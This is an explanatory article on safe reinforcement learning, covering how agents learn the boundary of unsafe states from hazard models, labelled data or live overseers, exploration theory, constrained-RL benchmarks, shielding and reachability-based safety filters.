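# Teaching a Learning Agent Which States Are Unsafe: Hazard Models, Labelled Data and Live Overseers

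## Unsafe states, their boundary and the three ways to learn it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what follows and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts it learns to favour the actions that brought more reward. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in their review of the field, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method as suited to tasks with an obvious goal but no obvious way to reach it. Chess is an example, because few people could write down how to win even though the definition of winning is simple.

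An agent can learn what an action does by trying it, which researchers call exploration. This is useful but risky. OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for measuring how safely agents learn, with the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random at the start of training and may hit a worker. A fence around the arm would protect workers, but an agent that moves about in the world often can't be fenced in. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues write in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022) that such an agent has to drive a car off a cliff to learn not to. To prevent such accidents, developers have to supply the knowledge beforehand. They can write a model of the hazards, collect data in which somebody has labelled them, or appoint an overseer who judges each action as the agent proposes it.

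The usual mathematical description of the learning problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A moving robot's state therefore has to include its speed, because its position alone does not determine where it will be a moment later. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. Learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

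Nothing in this description puts a state off limits. A developer can attach a penalty to accidents, but sometimes the agent still earns the most reward by having them. In an example from OpenAI, a car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving brings the higher return. Many safety researchers therefore specify the forbidden states separately from the reward.

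### Where the danger begins

The **failure set** contains the states that are themselves harmful, such as having fallen off a ledge. The **unrecoverable set** contains the failure set plus every state from which no available action can prevent failure. All other states form the **safe set**, from which the agent can avoid failure forever if it acts well. The agent has to learn the **boundary** between the safe set and the unrecoverable set.

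A robot drives in a straight line towards a ledge 10 m from its starting point. Its brakes slow it by 2 m/s every second. At speed v, the robot needs v/2 seconds to stop and its average speed while braking is v/2, so its stopping distance is v²/4. The robot is in the safe set if its position plus its stopping distance is at most 10 m.

| Speed | Time to stop | Stopping distance | Boundary, measured from the start |
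|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1 s | 1 m | 9 m |
| 4 m/s | 2 s | 4 m | 6 m |
| 6 m/s | 3 s | 9 m | 1 m |
| 6.3 m/s | 3.2 s | 10 m | 0 m |

When the speed rises from 4 to 6 m/s, the boundary moves 5 m closer to the start, although the ledge stays where it is. Above about 6.3 m/s, the robot cannot avoid going over the ledge, even from the start. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, derives the same formula for a robot approaching a wall and plots the boundary as a parabola in position and speed.

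Suppose the robot reaches the 7 m mark at 4 m/s and only then brakes as hard as it can. It needs 4 m to stop but has only 3 m left, so one second later it goes over the edge at 2 m/s. During that second it has not fallen, and a check that looks only for falls finds nothing wrong. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes the general point that keeping out of the failure set step by step is not enough, because some states outside the set lead to failure in finite time whatever the controller does.

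Papers define "safe" differently, which makes them hard to compare. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) calls every state outside the failure set safe, even when a robot has stumbled beyond recovery but is not yet on the ground. It calls a state "viable" if failure is still avoidable from there. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses "unsafe" only for states that people have defined as harmful, and puts a car doing 80 km/h one metre from the curb in a separate class, "irrecoverable".

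When chance plays a part, requiring a policy to avoid failure forever is too strict, because a strong enough gust could eventually push any robot over the ledge. Eisele and colleagues therefore count a state as viable if some policy avoids failure over a limited number of steps T with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small risk that the developer accepts.

Locating the boundary requires knowing which states are harmful and which states and actions lead to them. In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) state that, in systems without chance, the failure states a practitioner specifies and the dynamics, the rule by which actions change the state, uniquely determine which states are unrecoverable and which are safe. The ledge robot shows that both parts are needed. On a wet floor, the brakes may slow the robot at only 1 m/s². Its stopping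 distance at 4 m/s then grows from 4 m to 8 m, so the boundary moves from 6 m to 2 m although the ledge has not moved. If the floor is dry but a person is sitting at the 8 m mark, the boundary at 4 m/s is at 4 m, although the brakes are as good as before.

Knowledge of consequences is usually the harder part to get. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets. Anyone can see that sweets on the table are a failure, but it is much harder to tell which tug on the bag has already made the spill certain. Harmful states can also be hard to describe. A person recognises a spill at a glance but would struggle to define one in coordinates. The choice between the three sources therefore depends partly on whether people can define the harmful states or only recognise them.

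### A model, a set of recordings, a person with a button

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez observe that an agent cannot entirely avoid bad outcomes without some outside knowledge of its environment. The forms they list are a simulator, a dataset of recorded behaviour and a person who knows the environment. For the ledge robot, these are a written model, labelled recordings and somebody with a stop button.

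A **hazard model** is an explicit description of which states are harmful and how actions lead to them. The robot's model needs only two facts: any position beyond 10 m is a failure, and full braking reduces speed by 2 m/s every second. An engineer or domain expert supplies the model, but somebody must first measure the ledge and test the brakes, and the robot needs sensors that report its position and speed. With the model, a program can work out the whole boundary before the robot moves. It can then run a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces any that would leave the safe set. A simulator serves the same purpose if it reproduces the dynamics and somebody has defined what counts as failure in it, though its physics will differ somewhat from the real machine's.

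**Labelled hazard data** are recorded or generated states, actions or whole runs marked safe or unsafe. Using them requires no equation, but it does require runs with examples on both sides of the boundary and a person or program able to label them. In one of their simulated tests, Nakamura and colleagues generated 2,000 runs of a car steering at random near an obstacle, and a program labelled every camera image by looking up the car's true position. Outside a simulator, the true position is usually unavailable. The obvious way to get examples of a robot falling is to record real falls.

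What an agent can learn from labelled data depends on which states the labels mark. Suppose a recording shows the robot rolling at 4 m/s and going over the edge without ever braking. Up to the 6 m mark, it could still have stopped. If the labeller marks the whole run as unsafe, those first 6 m get the wrong label. If the labeller marks only the fall, the data describe the failure set but don't show where the boundary of the unsafe states lies. Nakamura and colleagues used labels that mark only the failure and added a dynamics model, which predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action. They trained it on recorded images and actions, then used it to work out which states lead to a visible failure.

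A **live overseer** is a person, or a program standing in for one, who judges the agent's proposed actions while it runs. This method needs the least preparation, because nobody has to describe the ledge or collect examples of falls. Rahtz and colleagues, whose own method also relies on human judgement, assume only that a person can recognise when a run contains an unsafe state or is heading towards one. Evans's *Safe RL + Human Intervention* defines a catastrophe as whatever the overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances, even during training. Leaving the road and hitting a pedestrian is a catastrophe, while driving too slowly is only a poor action, which the overseer allows.

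DeepMind (2019) pointed out that existing methods of training on human feedback had people evaluate what the agent had already done, so it had to visit an unsafe state before anyone could object. A stop button helps only if the person presses it early enough. If the overseer takes half a second to react, the robot covers 2 m in that time at 4 m/s, so the overseer has to decide by the 4 m mark, not the 6 m mark. At 6 m/s the robot covers 3 m, so the overseer would have to decide at least 2 m before the starting point. The overseer also has to keep watching for as long as the robot runs. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez conclude that intervention guarantees zero violations if the person always acts correctly, but that it takes a prohibitive amount of human time in complex environments.

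In practice, developers mix these sources. Eisele and colleagues start from a failure set that a person has defined and train a dynamics model on a batch of recorded data. Their method gets its knowledge of which states are harmful from the person's definition, and its knowledge of what actions lead to from the data. For any method, it helps to identify the source of each kind of knowledge separately.

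### Misses, false alarms and changed conditions

A boundary learned from any of these sources is an estimate. A detector is a classifier trained to label a state or action as safe or unsafe, and it can make two kinds of error. A **miss** is an unsafe case labelled safe, and a **false alarm** is a safe case labelled unsafe. Suppose the true boundary for 4 m/s is at 6 m. If a detector places it at 7 m, every state between 6 m and 7 m is a miss, and a robot that relies on the detector may go over the edge. If the detector places it at 5 m, the states between 5 m and 6 m are false alarms, and the robot stops with at least a metre to spare but loses the use of some safe floor.

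Developers can usually trade one error for the other. Sue and colleagues compute a safety score for each action and allow the action only if its score exceeds a threshold; raising the threshold makes their filter more cautious. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled examples to set a threshold at which the detector catches failures with at least a chosen probability. A detector that flags every state has no misses, but it is useless because it keeps the robot from leaving its starting position.

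Average accuracy is a poor guide here because most states are easy to classify and the mistakes that matter are close to the boundary. According to Derajić, a small error in the estimated safety value there can make an unsafe state appear safe. Derajić adds that a low error on sampled states does not ensure a low error between the samples or outside the range of the training data.

A **distribution shift** is a difference between the situations in the training data and those met later. Suppose all the recordings come from a dry floor and the robot then works on a wet one. At 4 m/s the true boundary is now at 2 m, but the detector still places it at 6 m, so it misses the unsafe states in the 4 m between. The written model makes the same error unless someone corrects its braking figure. An overseer used to dry floors will probably also press too late, though a person may notice that the floor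 is wet.

### Training the agent and testing it

Each source can be used to train the agent or to test it, and the two uses have different requirements. In training, the information changes what the agent does. A filter can use the written model to brake the robot while it learns, the labelled runs can teach it a penalty for dangerous states, and the overseer's interventions can become examples of what to avoid. A **pre-deployment test** checks the agent before it acts where its mistakes have real consequences. The tester runs the finished policy from many combinations of starting position and speed, in a simulation or on a padded track, and counts how often it ends up beyond the boundary.

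Speed matters much more for a filter than for a test. Derajić notes that a controller may query a safety function hundreds of times per second, whereas a test can run overnight. A calculation too slow to steer a robot can therefore still work well for testing. Nakamura and colleagues used one this way for the simulated car, grading their learned filter against a conventional numerical solution of the boundary, which they treated as the truth.

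A good task score does not replace a test of the safety boundary itself. Tan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pole on a moving cart, then used what each network had learned to estimate the set of safe states. Two versions of the network earned almost the same average return, 493 and 500. The conditions for a valid safety boundary held at 48 percent of the sampled states for one version and 75 percent for the other. The less valid version also counted more states as safe, 77 percent against 48, so it would have looked like the more convenient choice.

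The test also needs information that did not come from the training. Eisele and colleagues, who train their filter entirely inside a learned dynamics model, write that the filter's safety carries over to the real environment only as far as the model is accurate, and they check that accuracy separately. If the ledge robot is trained and tested on the same model, which assumes it can brake at 2 m/s², it will brake at the 6 m mark from 4 m/s and pass every time. On the wet floor, the same policy takes it over the edge at 2.8 m/s.

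## Why trial and error alone cannot find the boundary safely

Without a model, recordings or an overseer, the ledge robot can still look for the boundary by driving at 4 m/s and braking a little later on each run. Once it brakes beyond the 6 m mark, it falls and breaks, and can learn nothing more. After an earlier run that ended at 9 m, the robot could have worked out that it had 1 m to spare only if it knew where the ledge was and assumed that the rest of the floor was equally dry, and it had learned neither from its own runs.

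*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a choice between two untried actions, called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to a state that gives 0 forever. The agent cannot tell them apart beforehand, so it has to guess, and it cannot recover from a wrong guess.

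Most reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem through assumptions that rule out permanent accidents. Either the agent returns to a starting state after each episode (a run of limited length), or it can always get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity.

### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped these assumptions. Their agent gets one life without restarts. It knows nothing about its environment except that a computer could calculate the probabilities of what it will observe. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward from the present moment on, scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward forever. The agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in every such environment, its own value V^π approaches the best achievable value V*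 with probability 1:

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0, where h is the history so far.

This is a weak requirement, because V* is the best value achievable from whatever state the agent has reached. A robot lying below the ledge, where every action earns nothing, meets it whatever the robot does.

Even so, Cohen and colleagues proved that for such an agent any given event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible as long as the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation from which a fixed course of action would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either something destroys the agent or, after some point, it never again has a real opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that cannot even destroy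 itself has lost most of its ability to act.

The proof relies on the "No Heaven" assumption that, in the true environment, no course of action has a value that approaches 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it cannot keep receiving it almost all the time forever. If it could reach a state where it did, and recognise that state, it could stop exploring.

Suppose, for contradiction, that the robot has tried some manoeuvre n times and never tries it again, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the next try, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. A computer could generate this environment too, so the guarantee must also hold there. Everything the robot has observed fits both environments. In the imagined one, the best achievable value at each new opportunity is 1, but the robot's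 value stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption because it doesn't try. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee. The robot must therefore try again, and the same argument applies after every further try. If each try carries a 1 percent chance of destruction, the robot has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 tries and about a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000.

One researcher wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he could never rule it out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

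The theorem does not specify when the destruction will happen, and it does not apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian agent, which weighs the possible environments by probability. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other may start to give a reward of 1 at some unknown step, or never. The agent tries the uncertain action early on. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it assigns a probability of 102/103 to "never". Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the certain action, so the agent stops exploring. Stopping is sensible, but when the agent stops depends on the probabilities it started with, which it did not get by trial and error.

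Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which leaves the exploring to a mentor. Mentee keeps one set of probabilities over possible environments and another over possible mentor policies. At each step it estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for a while, and the higher the estimate, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward. They proved that the probability of handing over falls to zero, because Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. They also proved that its value ends up at least as high as the mentor's.

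Mentee was tested on a 10 by 10 grid, where an agent that entered a trap lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed over control on about 7 percent of steps. It earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The proofs cover only the safety of exploration, so Mentee can still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen. The full version of Mentee is also an idealisation because it weighs every computable environment, while the version on the grid had to consider only four possible contents for each cell.

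### How often the agent has to ask

Cohen and colleagues' guarantees hold in the limit and put no figure on the requests an agent makes along the way. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied that cost directly. In each of T rounds their agent receives an input x_t and either chooses an action y_t or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all T rounds, and the agent's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the mentor's:

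R_T = ∏ μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t)

Here π^m is the mentor's policy, and the products run over all rounds. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

In standard learning theory, payoffs add up, and an agent need only shrink its average shortfall. But the chances of surviving each round multiply, so small risks build up quickly. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of surviving each round has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

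The mentor's advice about one input is useful only if it says something about others. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume **local generalization**: there is a number L such that, for all inputs x and x′,

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The left side compares doing what the mentor would do at x with copying what the mentor did at x′. The right side is L times the distance between the two inputs. Copying the mentor's action from a similar situation can therefore add only a small risk.

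Whether the inequality holds on the ledge depends on the mentor. Suppose the robot is moving at 4 m/s, its boundary is at 6 m, and crossing the boundary counts as the catastrophe. A mentor who lets the robot roll until the last moment violates the inequality, because copying "keep rolling" from a millimetre earlier turns certain safety into certain failure, and no finite L permits such a jump. A mentor who brakes from 4 m onwards satisfies it with L at about 0.5 per metre, because "keep rolling" is catastrophic only near the 6 m mark, about 2 m from the nearest place where the mentor advised it.

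A better encoding of the states can also help. In an example from the 2025 paper, if cancer risk rises abruptly for any spot over 3 mm on an X-ray, a good encoding places a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart. The agent needs only the resulting distances between states, but whoever supplies them must already know roughly where the boundary lies.

Local generalization is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help shrinks to zero as the number of rounds T grows, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. In that worst case, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. This holds even when the inputs are random points between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them all in advance.

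The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into sections. Either of two actions may be the safe one in each section, independently of the others, so the agent learns nothing about one section by asking a question in another. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess carries little risk, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of getting through all the rounds is about 1 in 77,000.

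Ruling out such cases requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force a learner to make by picking the inputs one by one. The other is that the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs do not concentrate too heavily in any small region. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. It is 1 for rules of the form "brake beyond some point", but grows without limit for the patchwork in the impossibility proof.

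Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both go to zero as T grows. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and usually follows one drawn according to the weights. In randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagreed, which limits the number of mistakes. It also asks whenever it has not seen the mentor choose the proposed action for a similar input, which limits the harm from each mistake.

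In that model, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. The theory also compares it with the mentor on the same inputs, so an agent that steers itself into a bad region is not penalized for going there. In the 2025 follow-up, Plaut and colleagues let actions determine later states, with no resets and infinitely many states. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so if the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. They prove that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much as the mentor, with regret at most T + 1 times its regret under the earlier measure. As before, average regret per step and the rate of asking for help go to zero. They believe this is the first such guarantee for an infinite state space with irreversible errors.

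The drawback is the number of questions the agent has to ask. Ignoring constant factors, this grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Over a million steps, the agent would ask questions on 3 percent of steps for one dimension, 53 percent for ten and 93 percent for a hundred. The authors say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, both because of these bounds and because it has to measure the similarity of states perfectly. They suggest that an initial set of recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

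An agent can also do without a mentor if it has a safe fallback. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) gives the agent a policy that works in familiar situations and the option to abstain, which always yields a reward of 0. Acting yields a reward of at most 1, but the reward can be arbitrarily negative. Liaw and Plaut assume that the reward changes gradually with distance from the familiar, a smoothness assumption like those in the Gaussian-process methods of a later section. The agent acts only within a certain distance of the familiar and stops acting wherever it has evidence of harm. Its average regret goes to zero if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. They also prove that an agent that always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the input, can have infinite expected regret. If every input is far from the familiar, no algorithm can guarantee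 success, because the agent learns nothing by abstaining and acting may be disastrous.

### Learning a constraint by breaking it

Applied researchers mostly treated accidents as a quantity to limit. In constrained reinforcement learning, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected total reward of policy π, J_c its expected total cost and d a limit that the designer chooses. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed this as the standard formulation of safe exploration. A small penalty in the reward may not deter accidents, as with the car that profits from reckless driving, and they argued that a large one may keep the agent from learning anything.

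Safety Gym, a benchmark by Ray and colleagues, has three simulated robots that move to a goal, press buttons or push a box among hazards such as forbidden circles on the floor, fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes at random in every episode. The benchmark counts the steps with an unsafe contact, and in their experiments Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. The two simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so a training run that averaged 25 unsafe steps per episode would contain 250,000 in total.

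The table gives averages over all 18 environments with hazards, relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the costs. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian raise the penalty for costs while the agent exceeds the limit and lower it otherwise. CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) is designed to enforce the limit at every update.

| Algorithm | Reward of final policy | Cost above the limit, final policy | Rate of unsafe steps in training |
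|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The two Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit by the end of training, but earned much less reward. They still took about a quarter as many unsafe steps during training as an algorithm that ignored safety. Ray and colleagues explain that standard agents that neither model their environment nor store past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". In Safety Gym these events do no lasting damage, because a robot that enters a forbidden circle can drive out again.

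Later benchmarks, including the successor Safety-Gymnasium, kept the separate costs. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) report in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that most comparisons use the final policy's reward and cost, and some add the average cost over training. They object that a total doesn't show how the costs arose. In their example, two paths have similar totals, but one stays in the forbidden zone for eight steps in a row and the other for at most three. They propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. This distinguishes brief violations from long ones, although duration is a poor guide to severity where a single step can be fatal.

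A deeper weakness of a limit on expected cost is that it permits occasional reckless episodes. Liaw and Plaut point out that proofs of zero constraint violation generally assume a bounded cost per step and a fallback policy that stays below the limit by a known margin. With Safety Gym's limit of 25, a fallback policy that costs 10 per episode and a worst possible episode that costs 1,000, the agent can behave as recklessly as it likes in 1.5 percent of episodes, use the fallback policy in the rest, and still meet the limit on average. If there were no upper bound on the cost of an accident, the permitted share of reckless episodes would be zero.

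### Accidents in a simulator

One way to avoid real accidents is to train the agent in a simulator. A simulated robot can fall off a ledge a million times, with the program resetting it after each fall, and only the finished policy runs on a real floor. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern agents that get no restarts. Ray and colleagues noted that simulators had made most of the successes of trial-and-error learning possible, but they still expected training to move into the real world because interactions between people and AI systems are hard to simulate.

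How well the reply works depends on what "safe exploration" means, and AI safety researchers have disagreed about that. One view separates exploration within an episode from exploration across episodes. Within an episode, the agent explores to learn what situation it is in, for instance by testing its brakes before it nears the ledge. Training for reward already encourages this caution, because carelessness lowers the reward in that same episode. Across episodes, the training process needs varied experience, so designers make the agent try things that may lower its reward in the current episode. On this view, safe exploration means making exploration across episodes less harmful. Resets prevent much of that harm, but the problem remains for systems that learn while deployed, where collecting crash data requires crashing a real car.

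The rival definition, closer to ordinary usage in machine learning, is that the agent makes no accidental mistakes even while it learns. Critics object that it doesn't specify who decides which mistakes are accidental. To an engineer, every unintended failure is an accident, which would include most of AI safety. Judged by the agent's own goals, avoiding accidents is just competence. If the training objective is the standard, every failure to generalise is an accident. Defenders of the definition answer that current methods take the engineer's point of view, since the engineer knows what a collision is and uses that knowledge to guide training, ideally without causing any collisions. Hazard models, labelled data and live overseers all fit this description because each brings a person's knowledge into the training.

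Learning may also stop being divided into episodes. People learn without resets, and some researchers expect AI systems to do the same. The two kinds of exploration would then merge, and a simulator would protect only the early part of an agent's learning.

An agent that is trained in a simulator and stops learning on release can still meet a hazard that the simulator lacked. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and then finds a vase there. Its training gives it no evidence about whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Adding vases to the simulator solves this case, but nobody can add everything, and the world keeps changing after training ends. A simulator, like any hazard model, covers only the hazards that somebody has put into it. Training in one keeps the accidents of trial and error out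 of the real world, but it still requires outside knowledge of which hazards to include.

### What a source has to supply

Any source of safety information has to cover actions the agent has not yet tried and states that nobody has described or labelled. A written hazard model covers new states through its equations, and a detector does so through the similarities it has learned. An overseer has to be present when the new state comes up.

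The error rate has to be low enough for the whole period of use. A developer who accepts a 1 percent risk of catastrophe over a million steps can allow an average risk of only about 1 in 100 million per step.

Finally, the agent must recognise when its source does not show whether a state is safe, and it must have a safe action to take when that happens. Mentee hands over control, and Liaw and Plaut's agent abstains. The ledge robot's safe action is to brake, so it must recognise an unfamiliar floor while it can still stop.

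## Enforcing a hazard model that is known in advance

If engineers know where the ledge is and how well the brakes work, the robot doesn't have to learn which states are unsafe by falling or by asking an overseer. The engineers specify the failure set and the dynamics, and a program works backwards from failure to find the unrecoverable set, which contains the states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. A safety filter then keeps the robot out of that set.

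### Working backwards from failure

A robot has to cross a grid of 12 cells from A1 to C4. At each step it moves one cell right or one cell down, and it can stop only at C4. There is a hole at C2. Cell B2 is slippery, so a robot that tries to move right from there may slide down into the hole instead.

The program repeatedly adds to the unrecoverable set any cell from which every available move might lead to a cell already in the set.

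- **Start.** The set contains only the hole, C2.
- **Round 1.** The only move from C1 is right, into the hole, so C1 joins. From B2, moving down leads into the hole and moving right may do so, so B2 joins too.
- **Round 2.** From B1 the robot can go right to B2 or down to C1. Both are now in the set, so B1 joins.
- **Round 3.** From A1 the robot can still go right to A2, and from A2 it can go right to A3. No cell joins, and the program stops.

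| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | safe (start) | safe | safe | safe |
| **B** | joins in round 2 | slippery, joins in round 1 | safe | safe |
| **C** | joins in round 1 | hole | safe | safe (goal) |

The filter needs to block only two moves, down from A1 and down from A2. Without the slippery cell, B1 and B2 would both be safe.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do the same calculation for a drone flying between buildings and treat the wind as an opponent that always blows the wrong way. This gives an absolute guarantee, but it ignores how likely each accident is. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute a risk for each action a in each state s:

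risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P is the probability that the action leads to s′, and p(s′) is the lowest probability of eventual failure that any policy can achieve from s′. The filter allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If the robot slides on 10 percent of its attempts to leave B2, moving down from A1 or A2 has a risk of 0.1. A filter with δ = 0.05 blocks both moves, and one with δ = 0.2 allows them.

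The threshold applies to each decision separately, so, as Könighofer and colleagues point out, an agent can take a permitted risk at every step and still exceed the intended total risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Le Court and colleagues, 2025) adds information to the state so that its filter can guarantee a limit on the total risk, provided that the safety-relevant dynamics are known.

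### Shielding from a logical specification

A shield is a filter that a program builds from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. With G for "always" and X for "at the next step", most of this reads:

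G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

A matching formula covers opening the valve. The second input is an abstraction, a simplified model with finitely many states that must allow everything the real tank can do. It leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent learns by trial and error. The program combines the two inputs into a game with 602 states, in which the agent sets the valve and the environment picks any flow that the model permits. Working backwards as on the grid, it finds the set W of game states from which the agent can always avoid a violation. In game state g, after observation l, the shield permits

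{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

where δ here stands for the function that gives the next game state. For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that an agent behind such a shield never violates the specification, during or after training, whatever learning algorithm it uses. They also proved that the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. Both results assume that the real environment behaves only in ways the abstraction allows.

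Pranger and Könighofer tested a shield with a risk threshold δ on a grid with lava and slippery tiles, where the agent had a 10 percent chance of slipping. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into the lava. They trained agents with δ = 0.01, with δ = 0.001 and without a shield, and averaged five runs of each. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it slipped into the lava throughout training.

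### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the ledge robot has no natural list of cells. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability replaces the list with a number for each state. The designer first defines a margin ℓ(x) that is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. For the ledge robot, ℓ is 10 m minus its position. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it controls itself as well as possible and disturbances, such as gusts, are as bad as the model permits:

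V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest future ℓ

A program starts with V = ℓ and repeatedly looks one step further ahead:

V(x) ← min{ ℓ(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)) }

Here u is the control, d the disturbance and f the dynamics. Suppose the robot is at 6.5 m and moving at 4 m/s. Its margin is 3.5 m. After one second of full braking it is at 9.5 m, so looking one second ahead lowers the value to 0.5 m. After another second it stops at 10.5 m, and the value falls to −0.5 m. Looking further ahead does not change the value. In general, V is 10 − position − speed²/4, and the boundary is where V = 0.

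The simplest filter lets the robot's own controller run while V is positive and switches to the best safe action when V reaches zero. If the model is right and the filter can act at any instant, the robot never enters the failure set.

Real controllers, however, act at intervals. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) measured how this affects the guarantee. A simulated car moved at 0.3 m/s through an enclosure with four round obstacles. The filter had an exact model and perfect sensing, but could change the steering only every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Depending on the interval, only 5 to 11 of 100 runs were free of collisions. The ledge robot would have the same problem. At 4 m/s it covers 1.6 m in 0.4 seconds, so a filter that lets it continue at 5.9 m next checks it at 7.5 m, when it can no longer stop. Borquez's remedy is to switch earlier,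 in any state from which the worst possible action could reach the unrecoverable set before the next check. This raised the number of collision-free runs to between 67 and 86. The remaining collisions occurred because the calculation of V still assumed continuous control.

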